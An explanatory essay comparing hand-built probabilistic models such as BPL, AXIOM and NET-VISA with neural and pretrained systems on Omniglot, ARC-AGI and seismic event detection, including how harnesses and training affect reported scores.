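Suppose λ is 0.05 and the pen can continue straight, turn by 28 degrees or turn by 47 degrees. It goes straight 69% of the time, turns by 28 degrees 17% of the time, turns by 47 degrees 7% of the time, and lifts off 7% of the time. BPL tries several values of λ, so some walks take sharp turns more often than others.

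Lake and colleagues wrote this search specially for characters, because generic Markov chain Monte Carlo was slow and tended to get stuck. Russell acknowledged that most applications of probabilistic programs needed this kind of extra human work.

BPL can then judge whether a second image shows the same character. It takes each of the five programs and looks for the variation that best reproduces the new image:

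log P(new image | example) ≈ log Σ wᵢ × max [P(new image | drawing) × P(drawing | program i)]

The weight wᵢ is the probability of program i given the example, and the maximum is over possible drawings. If the characters match, a small variation in the strokes is enough to fit the new image. If they don't, BPL must either bend the strokes a long way, which makes the second factor tiny, or leave ink unexplained, which makes the first factor tiny. In one case from Lake and colleagues, the matching image scored −646, and two others scored −1,276 and −1,794. BPL also compares in reverse, fitting programs for the new image to the example, because its approximate search can miss a good fit in one direction.

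### The 20-way test

In the main test, a person or system sees one drawing of each of 20 unfamiliar characters from the same alphabet, then has to match a new drawing, by someone else, to one of them. The 400 trials covered ten alphabets, and forty people did ten trials each.

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network, trained to judge whether two images match | 8.0% |
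| BPL with three times the normal variation between drawings | 11.0% |
| Convolutional network, trained to name the background characters | 13.5% |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Hierarchical deep model, a neural model designed for one-shot learning | 34.8% |
| Measuring the distance between the inked areas | 38.8% |
| Guessing | 95% |

BPL made 13 errors in 400 trials and people made 18, but this doesn't show that the program is better than people, who had no incentive to be careful. Its lead over the networks was much larger, and seems to have depended on both the structure people had built in and what the program had learned. When Lake and colleagues removed the built-in division into strokes, BPL did no better than the convolutional network. When they spoiled what it had learned about variation, it did almost as badly.

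Lake and colleagues also retrained the systems twice, each time on a different set of only five background alphabets, a number they consider closer to what most people know. BPL's error rate rose only to 4.3% and 4.0%, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

BPL could use the same programs to draw. Judges saw nine drawings of a new character by people and nine by BPL, and identified the machine's 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When BPL invented new characters for an alphabet, judges identified its work 49% of the time. A network trained only to match images can't draw new examples of a character or invent new characters.

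### Neural networks on the same test

Omniglot became popular with neural network researchers, but many of them changed the test. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) distinguishes the versions. Some researchers rotated each background character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to get four times as many characters. Others chose the 20 candidates from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and trained on ten more alphabets.

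These changes make a large difference. Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network, which converts each image into a list of numbers and picks the candidate with the closest list. It learns through meta-learning, which here means training on thousands of practice tests made from the background characters. Its published error rate on the easy version was 4.0%, which looks about as good as a person's. On the original test its error rate was 13.7%, no better than that of the simple network of 2015.

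| System | Original test | Five background alphabets | Rotated characters added | Different alphabets and more training characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL, 2015 | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Attentive comparator, 2017 | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Neuro-symbolic hybrid, 2020 | 5.7% | – | – | – |
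| AttentiveMatcher, 2021 | 2.5% | 21% | 1.8% | – |

BPL's lead lasted only two years if rotated characters are allowed. In *Attentive Recurrent Comparators*, Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati (2017) built a network that looks back and forth between two images, choosing where to look next based on what it has seen so far. Its error rate was 1.5%, but they also trained it on stretched, sheared and shifted images.

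The lead on the original test lasted about six years. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) used a transformer called AttentiveMatcher to compare 256 regions in each of two images. Without rotated or distorted images, it made 10 errors in 400 trials (2.5%), against BPL's 13. The difference is small, and Polis and Ilin used ten additional alphabets to decide when to stop training. The two systems are therefore best regarded as equal, even though AttentiveMatcher had no built-in knowledge of pens or strokes.

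Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score, but it is not comparable with the others. They told the system that each of the 20 new drawings matched a different candidate, and it matched all of them at once, so it could correct a doubtful match by elimination. People and BPL judged each drawing separately.

With five background alphabets, BPL is still far ahead, with an error rate of 4.2% against 21%. When Polis and Ilin added rotated copies of the characters in those five alphabets, AttentiveMatcher's error rate fell to 4.9%. AttentiveMatcher therefore overtakes BPL on this test somewhere between five and 30 alphabets, and this simple change moves that point most of the way down to five. The change does rely on a little human knowledge, since somebody had to realise that a character turned on its side can serve as a new character.

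BPL also had the advantage of learning from recorded pen movements, while most of the networks learned only from images, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead. When Polis and Ilin gave their network the pen's path as a series of points, its error rate rose from 2.5% to 14.5%. They suspect it did worse because it lost the benefit of convolution. The recordings were valuable to BPL because its designers had also built the concept of a stroke into it.

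No later paper appears to report a result on the original test. Researchers still use Omniglot, but often with their own rules. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026), for example, pools the background and test alphabets and splits them again, which gives 1,298 training characters instead of 964. BPL's remaining lead with five background alphabets may therefore partly reflect a lack of interest, since few people need a system that has seen only 146 characters.

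### Replacing parts of the program with networks

BPL's assumptions also had drawbacks. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, point out that BPL treats the strokes of a character as largely independent, although real strokes are not. Without a supplementary procedure, the characters it invents from scratch look simpler than real ones.

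Their hybrid kept the overall program but replaced its library of movements and its four kinds of connection with three neural networks. The networks use the drawing so far to determine where the next stroke starts, what path it takes and whether the character is finished. The characters it invented looked more realistic, although Feinman and Lake did not test this with judges. The hybrid had a 5.7% error rate on the 20-way test, higher than BPL's. Feinman and Lake attribute BPL's accuracy to its rigid rules about how strokes connect. Those rules also made BPL worse at describing characters in general.

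The hybrid still needed recorded pen strokes, and *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (2022) notes that in practice it worked only on Omniglot. *Character Generation through Self-Supervised Vectorization* (2022) described a drawing agent that learned without stroke labels and handled four of the five Omniglot tasks, all except recognition. People specified less and less in these systems, as they did in the inverse graphics systems for vision, but they still assumed that somebody had drawn the image with a pen.

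### AXIOM's four models

*AXIOM* (2025), by researchers at the company VERSES and several universities, applies a similar idea to video games. AXIOM learns from the pixels on the screen and contains no neural network. It consists of four mixture models, which sort observations into clusters, each with its own typical values and spread.

- **Pixels to objects.** Each pixel has a colour and a position. AXIOM explains the picture as a set of coloured blobs, each with a centre, a width and a height, and treats every blob as an object.
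- **Object types.** It groups objects by colour and shape, so anything it learns about one ball applies to all similar balls.
- **Motions.** It keeps a shared list of simple rules of the form new state = D × old state + b, where D and b are learned numbers. A ball that falls three pixels per step follows the rule height = height − 3, and after a bounce it might follow height = height + 3.
- **Interactions.** It groups situations by features such as where an object is, what is nearest to it and how far away, what the player did, what reward followed, and which motion came next. One cluster might represent a ball that touches the paddle and starts to rise.

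AXIOM starts with very few clusters and adds more as it plays. It calculates the probability of each new observation under the best existing cluster. If this is less than α times the probability under an empty cluster, AXIOM creates a new one. For example, if α is 0.1 and the probability under an empty cluster is 0.01, AXIOM creates a new cluster when the probability under the best existing one is below 0.001. A single surprising event is enough to add a cluster, whereas a neural network usually needs many small adjustments to learn something new.

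Learning from single events could leave AXIOM with a long list of special cases. Every 500 steps, it tries merging pairs of interaction clusters and keeps the merges that improve a score based on predicted rewards and motions. If it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in three places, merging can let it predict a loss anywhere along the bottom edge. Without merging, it scored 45 instead of 190 in a game called Gold.

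To choose an action, AXIOM simulates between 64 and 512 possible futures. It favors those that it predicts will bring a high reward or new information about the game. The preference for information comes from a theory of the brain called active inference. Its value here was doubtful, since average scores were higher without it in eight of the ten games.

### Scores on ten new games

The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep learning systems known for learning from little experience. DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, learns a neural model of the game and uses it to decide what to do, and BBF learns which actions pay off without modelling the game. These are the average total rewards over 10,000 steps, from ten runs each:

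| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six games, tied for the highest in two and came last in two, Cross and Drive. The paper wrongly describes it as better than or level with both rivals in every game. AXIOM's leads in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are large compared with the variation between runs.

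The comparison of computation is also mixed:

| | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 6.5 million | 420 million |
| Time to learn from one step | 18 ms | 135 ms | 221 ms |
| Time to plan one step | 252 to 534 ms | None | 823 ms |
| Total for 10,000 steps | 45 to 92 minutes | 23 minutes | 174 minutes |

AXIOM learns quickly but plans slowly. Overall, it is two to four times faster than DreamerV3 and two to four times slower than BBF. VERSES (2025) mentioned only DreamerV3 in its press release headline, and called the contest an "Atari Challenge".

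The researchers created all ten games for this comparison, with the help of a language model, and called them Gameworld 10k. None is an Atari game. Every object is a single colour, and objects move smoothly and interact rarely, which fits AXIOM's assumptions almost perfectly. AXIOM would probably treat a character with a red hat and blue trousers as two objects, and a textured background as dozens. The researchers say they simplified the graphics to study how AXIOM learns motion and control. But the networks they compared it with can also handle complicated pictures, which gave them no advantage in these games.

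The researchers named Atari games and Minecraft as future work, and said that AXIOM would first need a way to discover its basic assumptions automatically. No results for AXIOM on harder games appear to have been published since. VERSES's *Active Inference Research* lists Gameworld 10k as AXIOM's achievement, and the company's robotics result comes from a separate paper.

AXIOM does show one practical benefit of a model that people can understand, which is that they can adjust it by hand. When the researchers changed the colours of all the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new kinds of object, and its score dipped while it relearned how they moved. The researchers could prevent this by setting it to recognise objects by shape alone. They could also raise its score in most games by specifying how close two objects must be to interact, though they had to find the right distance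 for each game separately. Such adjustments are quick to make for ten small games but would be a burden for thousands of large ones.

### Which networks are fair rivals?

DreamerV3 and BBF began each game with random weights and had to learn that the screen contains objects, that objects persist, and that nearby objects affect each other. AXIOM had these assumptions built in. The result shows that the assumptions are useful when experience is limited, but not that people have to supply them.

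The same problem affects comparisons with people. Lake and colleagues argue that a system should learn from about five alphabets because most people know only one or a few. But people have also spent years looking at objects and using pens. A network trained on only 146 characters is therefore not comparable to a person either, and one pretrained on photographs and drawings might be closer.

*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) goes to the opposite extreme with a method that uses one example and no background training. The paper describes the method's recognition accuracy as good but not excellent. If one-shot learning must exclude background training, BPL isn't a one-shot learner, because it was first trained on 964 characters.

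The right baseline for a structured model depends on the experiment's purpose. To measure how much a set of assumptions helps, researchers should start every system with the same small amount of data. But the objection to well-founded AI is about which system people will use, and users don't care whether its knowledge came from an expert or from pretraining. To test that objection, researchers should compare the structured model with the best pretrained network available, giving both the same few examples of the new task. They should count both the experts' time and a share of the pretraining among the resources used.

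Experience with related tasks can replace some built-in knowledge. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) trained several kinds of network on background alphabets, then tested them on 20 new characters with five examples of each. The background training greatly narrowed the differences between most of the designs. Transformers and even plain networks that had received it could beat convolutional networks that hadn't. Large pretrained models can also learn unfamiliar games. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 under the standard set-up.

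However, broad pretraining doesn't guarantee success with a few examples. *KamonBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 five labelled Japanese family crests, generated from a grammar of motifs and frames, and asked them to describe 20 more. Claude got none completely right and GPT got one, although both sometimes recognised individual parts. Two much smaller networks trained on the full dataset made one error between them. Five examples may have been too few to show the vocabulary and exact form of the answers, and stronger models have come out since.

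A better test of AXIOM would give a current pretrained agent the same ten games and the same 10,000 steps, then repeat the comparison with detailed graphics. No such test appears to exist. The pretrained agent would probably use far more computation per step, so AXIOM could still be the better choice for a small device even if it scored lower. A fair test on Omniglot would also need newly invented characters, because the originals have been online since 2015 and a pretrained model may already have seen them.

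## Puzzles with unstated rules

The ARC-AGI benchmarks come close to providing the test that Omniglot no longer can. Each puzzle follows a rule invented for that puzzle, the scored puzzles are secret, and pretrained models can compete with hand-built systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world and require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects hold together when they move. Children have this knowledge by about age four.

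### A grid puzzle and a program that solves it

A puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids, typically three, followed by an input grid on its own. The solver has to work out how inputs turn into outputs and then produce the missing output exactly, in at most two attempts. Real grids have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. Here is a small invented example, with digits for colours and dots for empty cells:

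```
          Example 1        Example 2        Test

input     . . . . 3        . . . . .        6 6 6 . .
          . 2 2 . .        4 . . 7 .        . . 6 . .
          . 2 . . .        . . 7 7 7        . . . . .
          . . . . .        . . . . .        . 8 . . .

output    3 3              . 4 .            ?
          3 .              4 4 4
```

Most people soon see that the output is the larger shape, cut out and repainted in the colour of the lone cell. The answer is therefore a row of three 8s with a fourth 8 below the last one.

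Early solvers searched for such rules among programs. A programmer wrote a library of operations on grids, and the computer tried them in every combination, keeping any program that turned all the example inputs into the right outputs. This program would pass:

find the shapes → pick the largest → crop the grid to it → paint it the other shape's colour

The same program with "lowest" in place of "largest" would also fit both examples, because in each one the larger shape also reaches further down. On the test grid the lowest shape is the single 8, so the second program would give the wrong answer, a single 6. A solver needs an inductive bias to choose between the two programs, or it can use its two attempts to try both.

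The computation needed for the search also grows very quickly with the length of the chain. A library of 100 operations gives 100 million chains of four operations and a trillion chains of six, so each additional step takes a hundred times more computation. If a rule needs an operation that is not in the library, the search cannot find the rule until somebody writes that operation.

### From hand-written operations to language models

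The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams competing for $20,000. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over hand-written operations, and that this approach remained dominant for three years. The best score was still only 33% when the 2024 competition began. It rose to 55.5% over the next six months, according to ARC Prize (2024), which now runs the contests.

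Much of that rise came from test-time training, which trains a pretrained network a little further on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. Other systems kept the search over programs but had a language model write them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system by Ryan Greenblatt that generated thousands of candidate programs per puzzle and scored 43% in June 2024, at a cost of $40,000. By December, Jeremy Berman had reached 53.6% for $2,900 by repeatedly improving the most promising programs. That same month, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had been trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

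ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and combined more rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. Scores fell sharply, then recovered within about a year:

| Date | System | Score on hidden puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| September 2025 | Eric Pang: a language model builds up a library of Python programs | 26.0% | $3.97 |
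| September 2025 | Jeremy Berman: a language model evolves instructions in English | 29.4% | $30.40 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner: test-time training and artificial puzzles | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside software that refines its answers | 54% | $31 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

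Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with a score of 91.25%, up from NVARC's 24%. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard. In it, several copies of an open-source language model each write and test programs for a puzzle, and another step inspects and revises their answers. This is still program search, but nobody had to write a library of grid operations.

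Some of the 2025 entries were tiny. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million adjustable numbers that keeps a draft answer and some working notes and revises both up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 adjustable numbers and no pretraining. It trains a new network on each puzzle for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, about the same as the hand-written search in 2020. Its designers did build in symmetries, though, such as the fact that swapping two colours throughout a puzzle doesn't change its rule.

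The elaborate design of the Tiny Recursive Model may not have been necessary. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports about the same score with a small, fairly ordinary transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half.

Some researchers still use search without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a purely symbolic system that searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times less than NVARC, which is an advantage for anyone with a tiny budget. Combined with NVARC's network, AlexNot scored 31.5% on the competition leaderboard, so it must have solved puzzles that the network missed. But the best general models solve about three times as many puzzles as the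 combination does, and Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 partly reflect preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3's reasoning used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours in a test where nobody had given it that numbering. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the model had trained on many puzzles like those in the benchmark. A company can have a model generate millions of such puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. This is learning, as Sutton recommends, but it undermines a test that was supposed to be impossible to prepare for.

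### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, which makes it less useful to train on games that resemble the public ones.

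Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system's score on a level is

min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, matching the baseline on the first three and failing the rest earns (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. Thinking and running code are free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

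A score of 100% therefore means finishing everything about as efficiently as people who succeeded. The average person scores lower because many people don't finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48%.

At release, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the hidden games. Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts and found that the models most often failed because they noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never connected the two facts. GPT-5.5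 mistook a different game for the arcade game Breakout.

These failures looked like good evidence for structured AI. The models had read an enormous amount of text but could not build a working model of a world simple enough for most people to explore in ten minutes.

### What the scaffolds supplied

Many researchers responded by building that step into a scaffold (or harness), the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) required a coding agent to write each game's rules as a Python program. The program had to reproduce everything the agent had seen, and the scaffold repeatedly prompted the agent to replace special cases with simpler general rules. The agent tested plans inside its program before trying them in the game, and a tool stopped a plan as soon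 as a prediction failed. With GPT-5.5, this agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%.

GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% on the hidden games in the official harness. The public games are easier, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference. But hand-made scaffolds were unreliable. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one from Duke University, developed on three games, that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a version of one other game and left it at 0% on another.

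Some of what the scaffolds added was just memory. OpenAI found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

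Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, then took the earlier scaffold apart. One version of the agent had only to describe the game in words. The others added, in turn, a required Python model, requests to simplify it, and tools for checking it against past observations. Rodionov ran all four with two models at two levels of reasoning effort:

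- A better model or more reasoning raised the score of every version, often by more than the differences between versions.
- Requiring a Python model did not always help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that only had to use words did better than the one that also had to write a model.
- The full version, with checking, came first in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources.

With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent that only had to use words finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This shows that the designers no longer had to require a model of the game, but programs may still be useful, since the agent could write and run code at any time. The public games were already online when GPT-5.6 came out, so it may have seen them in training. Tufa Labs, which won a competition prize in June, had reached a similar conclusion.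 It told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools hurt its model, which did better when it improvised.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra almost solved the hidden games without a scaffold designed for them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two setups. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

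| Date | System | Games | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, standard harness | Hidden | 0.5% | – |
| May 2026 | DreamTeam: six agents with fixed roles and a shared Python model | Public | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| May 2026 | Coding agent with a required Python model, GPT-5.5 | Public | 58.1% | – |
| July 2026 | The same kind of agent | Public | 99.0% | $400 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | Hidden | 7.8% | – |
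| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | Hidden | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | Hidden | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness | Hidden | 70.3% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | Hidden | 100% | – |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months. Memory improved Astra's score more than extra thinking did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result in the standard harness.

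The adapter is a poor example of built-in knowledge in Sutton's sense. It contains nothing about games, and OpenAI already used the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent. People playing these games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness measures only how well a model does when its own notes are its only memory. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that measure with 81.2%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

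With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions even after AI could finish the games. The result also bears on Russell's complaint about sample efficiency. Astra needed a vast amount of training data, but it then learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people did.

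### The models that Astra wrote for itself

Astra's notes from these games look surprisingly like structured models. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had invented. In a game about mechanisms of adjustable length, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Another note lists which point on the screen operates which control.

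In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for a plan. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols and one to compare its predictions with what happened.

The models that failed in the spring had not formed a coherent account of the game, while the one that succeeded kept track of objects and rules in symbols and planned with them. A defender of structured AI can fairly say that the approach always recommended this. Rodionov's results also support the defender, since agents that checked an explicit model against the evidence scored highest in every setting of the main study.

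But no designer gave Astra the objects, the rules or the notation, whereas AXIOM's designers had to decide in advance that a game consists of objects that interact when close together. The history of the scaffolds also fits Sutton's account well. In May, researchers had to require a model of the game. By July, an agent that could write code no longer needed that requirement, and by September a general model needed only its memory. The designers' structure was useful for about four months, and a sufficiently capable learner can apparently supply whatever structure is useful.

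Nobody has shown that the notation caused the success. ARC Prize describes what Astra wrote but does not report how it performs when it has to write ordinary sentences instead. A compact notation also makes sense in a harness where notes are the only memory, so it may reflect that restriction as much as how Astra understands games. The best scores came from the adapter, where much of the relevant reasoning is hidden, so Astra is not the transparent system that Russell wants. A network's readable notes are useful evidence about its plans, but they don't explain why it wrote them or guarantee that it will follow them.

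### Small worlds with exact rules

These games suit symbolic models unusually well. Each one is a Python program with fixed rules, so code can certainly describe it exactly. The designers also avoided language, real-world images and split-second timing. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic.

The best results were also expensive. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $340 for each of the test's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished. This gap may not last, since Frieder's competition entry scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours.

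The assumption of determinism is harder to drop. In these games the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so an agent can replay its history through a proposed model and reject the model after one wrong prediction. With noisy measurements or partly random events, even a correct model would fail that check. An agent would then have to judge how probable the evidence is under each model, which is what probabilistic programs are designed to do.

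## Detecting earthquakes and nuclear tests with a hand-built probabilistic model

Seismic monitoring is a noisy problem of this kind, and it already uses a structured model, NET-VISA, which Russell helped build for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and the CTBTO runs a worldwide network of sensors to check that countries comply. Its data centre in Vienna turns the recordings into lists of earthquakes and explosions, which governments can examine for signs of a test.

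### From detections to events

Software at the data centre flags sudden increases in ground motion at each station. For each detection, it measures the time, the strength, the direction the wave came from and how steeply it arrived, which indicates how far it travelled. The next step, called association, is to work out which detections came from the same event, and where and when that event happened, without knowing in advance how many events there were.

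Detecting earthquakes and nuclear tests is hard, according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), because waves travel through the Earth at speeds that seismologists know only approximately, and up to 90% of detections are false. One week of data from March 2009 contained about 120,000 detections from roughly 120 stations, from which human analysts identified 832 events. The data centre's older program, Global Association, groups detections using rules that seismologists wrote. It missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half of the events it reported weren't real, so a large team of analysts had to correct its output.

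### What the model contains

NET-VISA consists of a generative model of how events produce detections and a search for the events that best explain the detections received. In plain words, the model reads:

```
events happen about 4.6 times an hour worldwide
for each event
    place       near past earthquakes 99.9%, anywhere on Earth 0.1%
    depth       anywhere down to 700 km
    magnitude   at least 2, and ten times rarer for each step up
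    for each station and each of 14 types of wave
        detected or not, depending on magnitude, depth and distance
        if detected
            arrival time = event time + travel time + error
            direction, steepness, strength and wave type, with errors
each station also produces false detections at its own usual rate
any detection may set off another one shortly afterwards
```

Arora's *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* calls this an open-universe model, meaning the number of objects isn't fixed beforehand. Russell's program for catching fake accounts has the same property.

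People chose the form of every line of the model. The travel times come from standard tables, and the rule for magnitudes is the Gutenberg–Richter law, which seismologists have used since the 1940s. Most of the other numbers were learned in about an hour from two and a half months of data, which contained 8,313 events that analysts had confirmed.

The designers also used the data to check their assumptions. Seismologists usually assume that errors in arrival times follow a bell curve. Arora and colleagues found that the real errors had a sharper peak and longer tails, so they used a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of an error of r seconds is

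(1 / 2b) × exp(−|r| / b)

where b measures the typical size of the errors at that station. The designers of speech recognisers had kept the bell curve for mathematical convenience, at some cost in accuracy.

The model calculates the chance of detection with a formula in which each extra unit of magnitude multiplies the odds by an amount specific to the station. Some stations have recorded very few waves of a given type, so the model pulls their estimates towards the average for all stations. As a station collects more data, its estimates depend more on its own record.

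The last line of the program accounts for repeat detections of the same wave. A wave dies away unevenly, so its later peaks can trigger the detector again. Up to half of all detections arise in this way. Without this line, the search would add false events to account for them, because the program would have no better explanation, just as the burglar alarm program has no good explanation for the neighbour's cat.

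### Two stations and two candidate events

To decide whether a candidate event is real, NET-VISA compares two explanations of the data: one with the event, and one in which the same detections are false. The ratio of their probabilities is the event's score:

score = prior × product, over stations and wave types, of

- 1 − d, if the station did not detect the wave
- d × f / g, if it did

Here d is the chance of detection, f is the probability density of the measurements if the event caused them, and g is their density if the detection was false. An event with a score below 1 probably did not occur.

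In an invented case, there is one type of wave and the only measurements are arrival times. Stations A and B each record one detection. Each station produces a false detection every ten minutes on average, so g is 1/600 per second, and b is 2 seconds. The two candidate events, X and Y, each have a prior of 0.01.

| | Event X | Event Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A detects it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A's detection compared with the predicted time | 2 seconds late | Exactly on time |
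| Chance that B detects it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B's detection compared with the predicted time | 2 seconds late | 4 minutes late |

A detection exactly on time has a density of 1/4 per second, which is 150 times the density for noise. For one that is two seconds late, the ratio is 55. B's detection came far too late to be from Y, so if Y happened, B failed to detect it. The main explanations then have these scores:

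| Explanation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both detections are false | – | 1 |
| X caused both | 0.01 × (0.8 × 55) × (0.5 × 55) | 12 |
| Y caused A's, and B's is false | 0.01 × (0.8 × 150) × (1 − 0.9) | 0.12 |
| Y caused A's, and X caused B's | 0.12 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) × (0.5 × 55) | 0.007 |

X is the best explanation. Y fits A's detection perfectly, but B should have detected Y and didn't. Without the factor of 0.1 for the missing detection at B, Y would score 1.2 and would be accepted as an event if X were not a candidate. Older methods for locating events generally ignore stations that detected nothing. If B had recorded nothing at all, X would score only 0.2, and the best explanation would be that A's detection was false.

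### The search

In real data there are far too many possible explanations to list. NET-VISA therefore starts by treating every new detection as false, then improves this explanation step by step:

1. It supposes that a detection is the first wave from an event at the surface. The wave's direction and steepness give a rough location. The program tries places around that point and keeps the best event if its score is above 1.
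2. It assigns each detection to the event and wave type that explain it best, or marks it as false.
3. It tries 100 random changes to each event's place, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best.
4. After many rounds of the second and third steps, it deletes any event whose score has fallen below 1.

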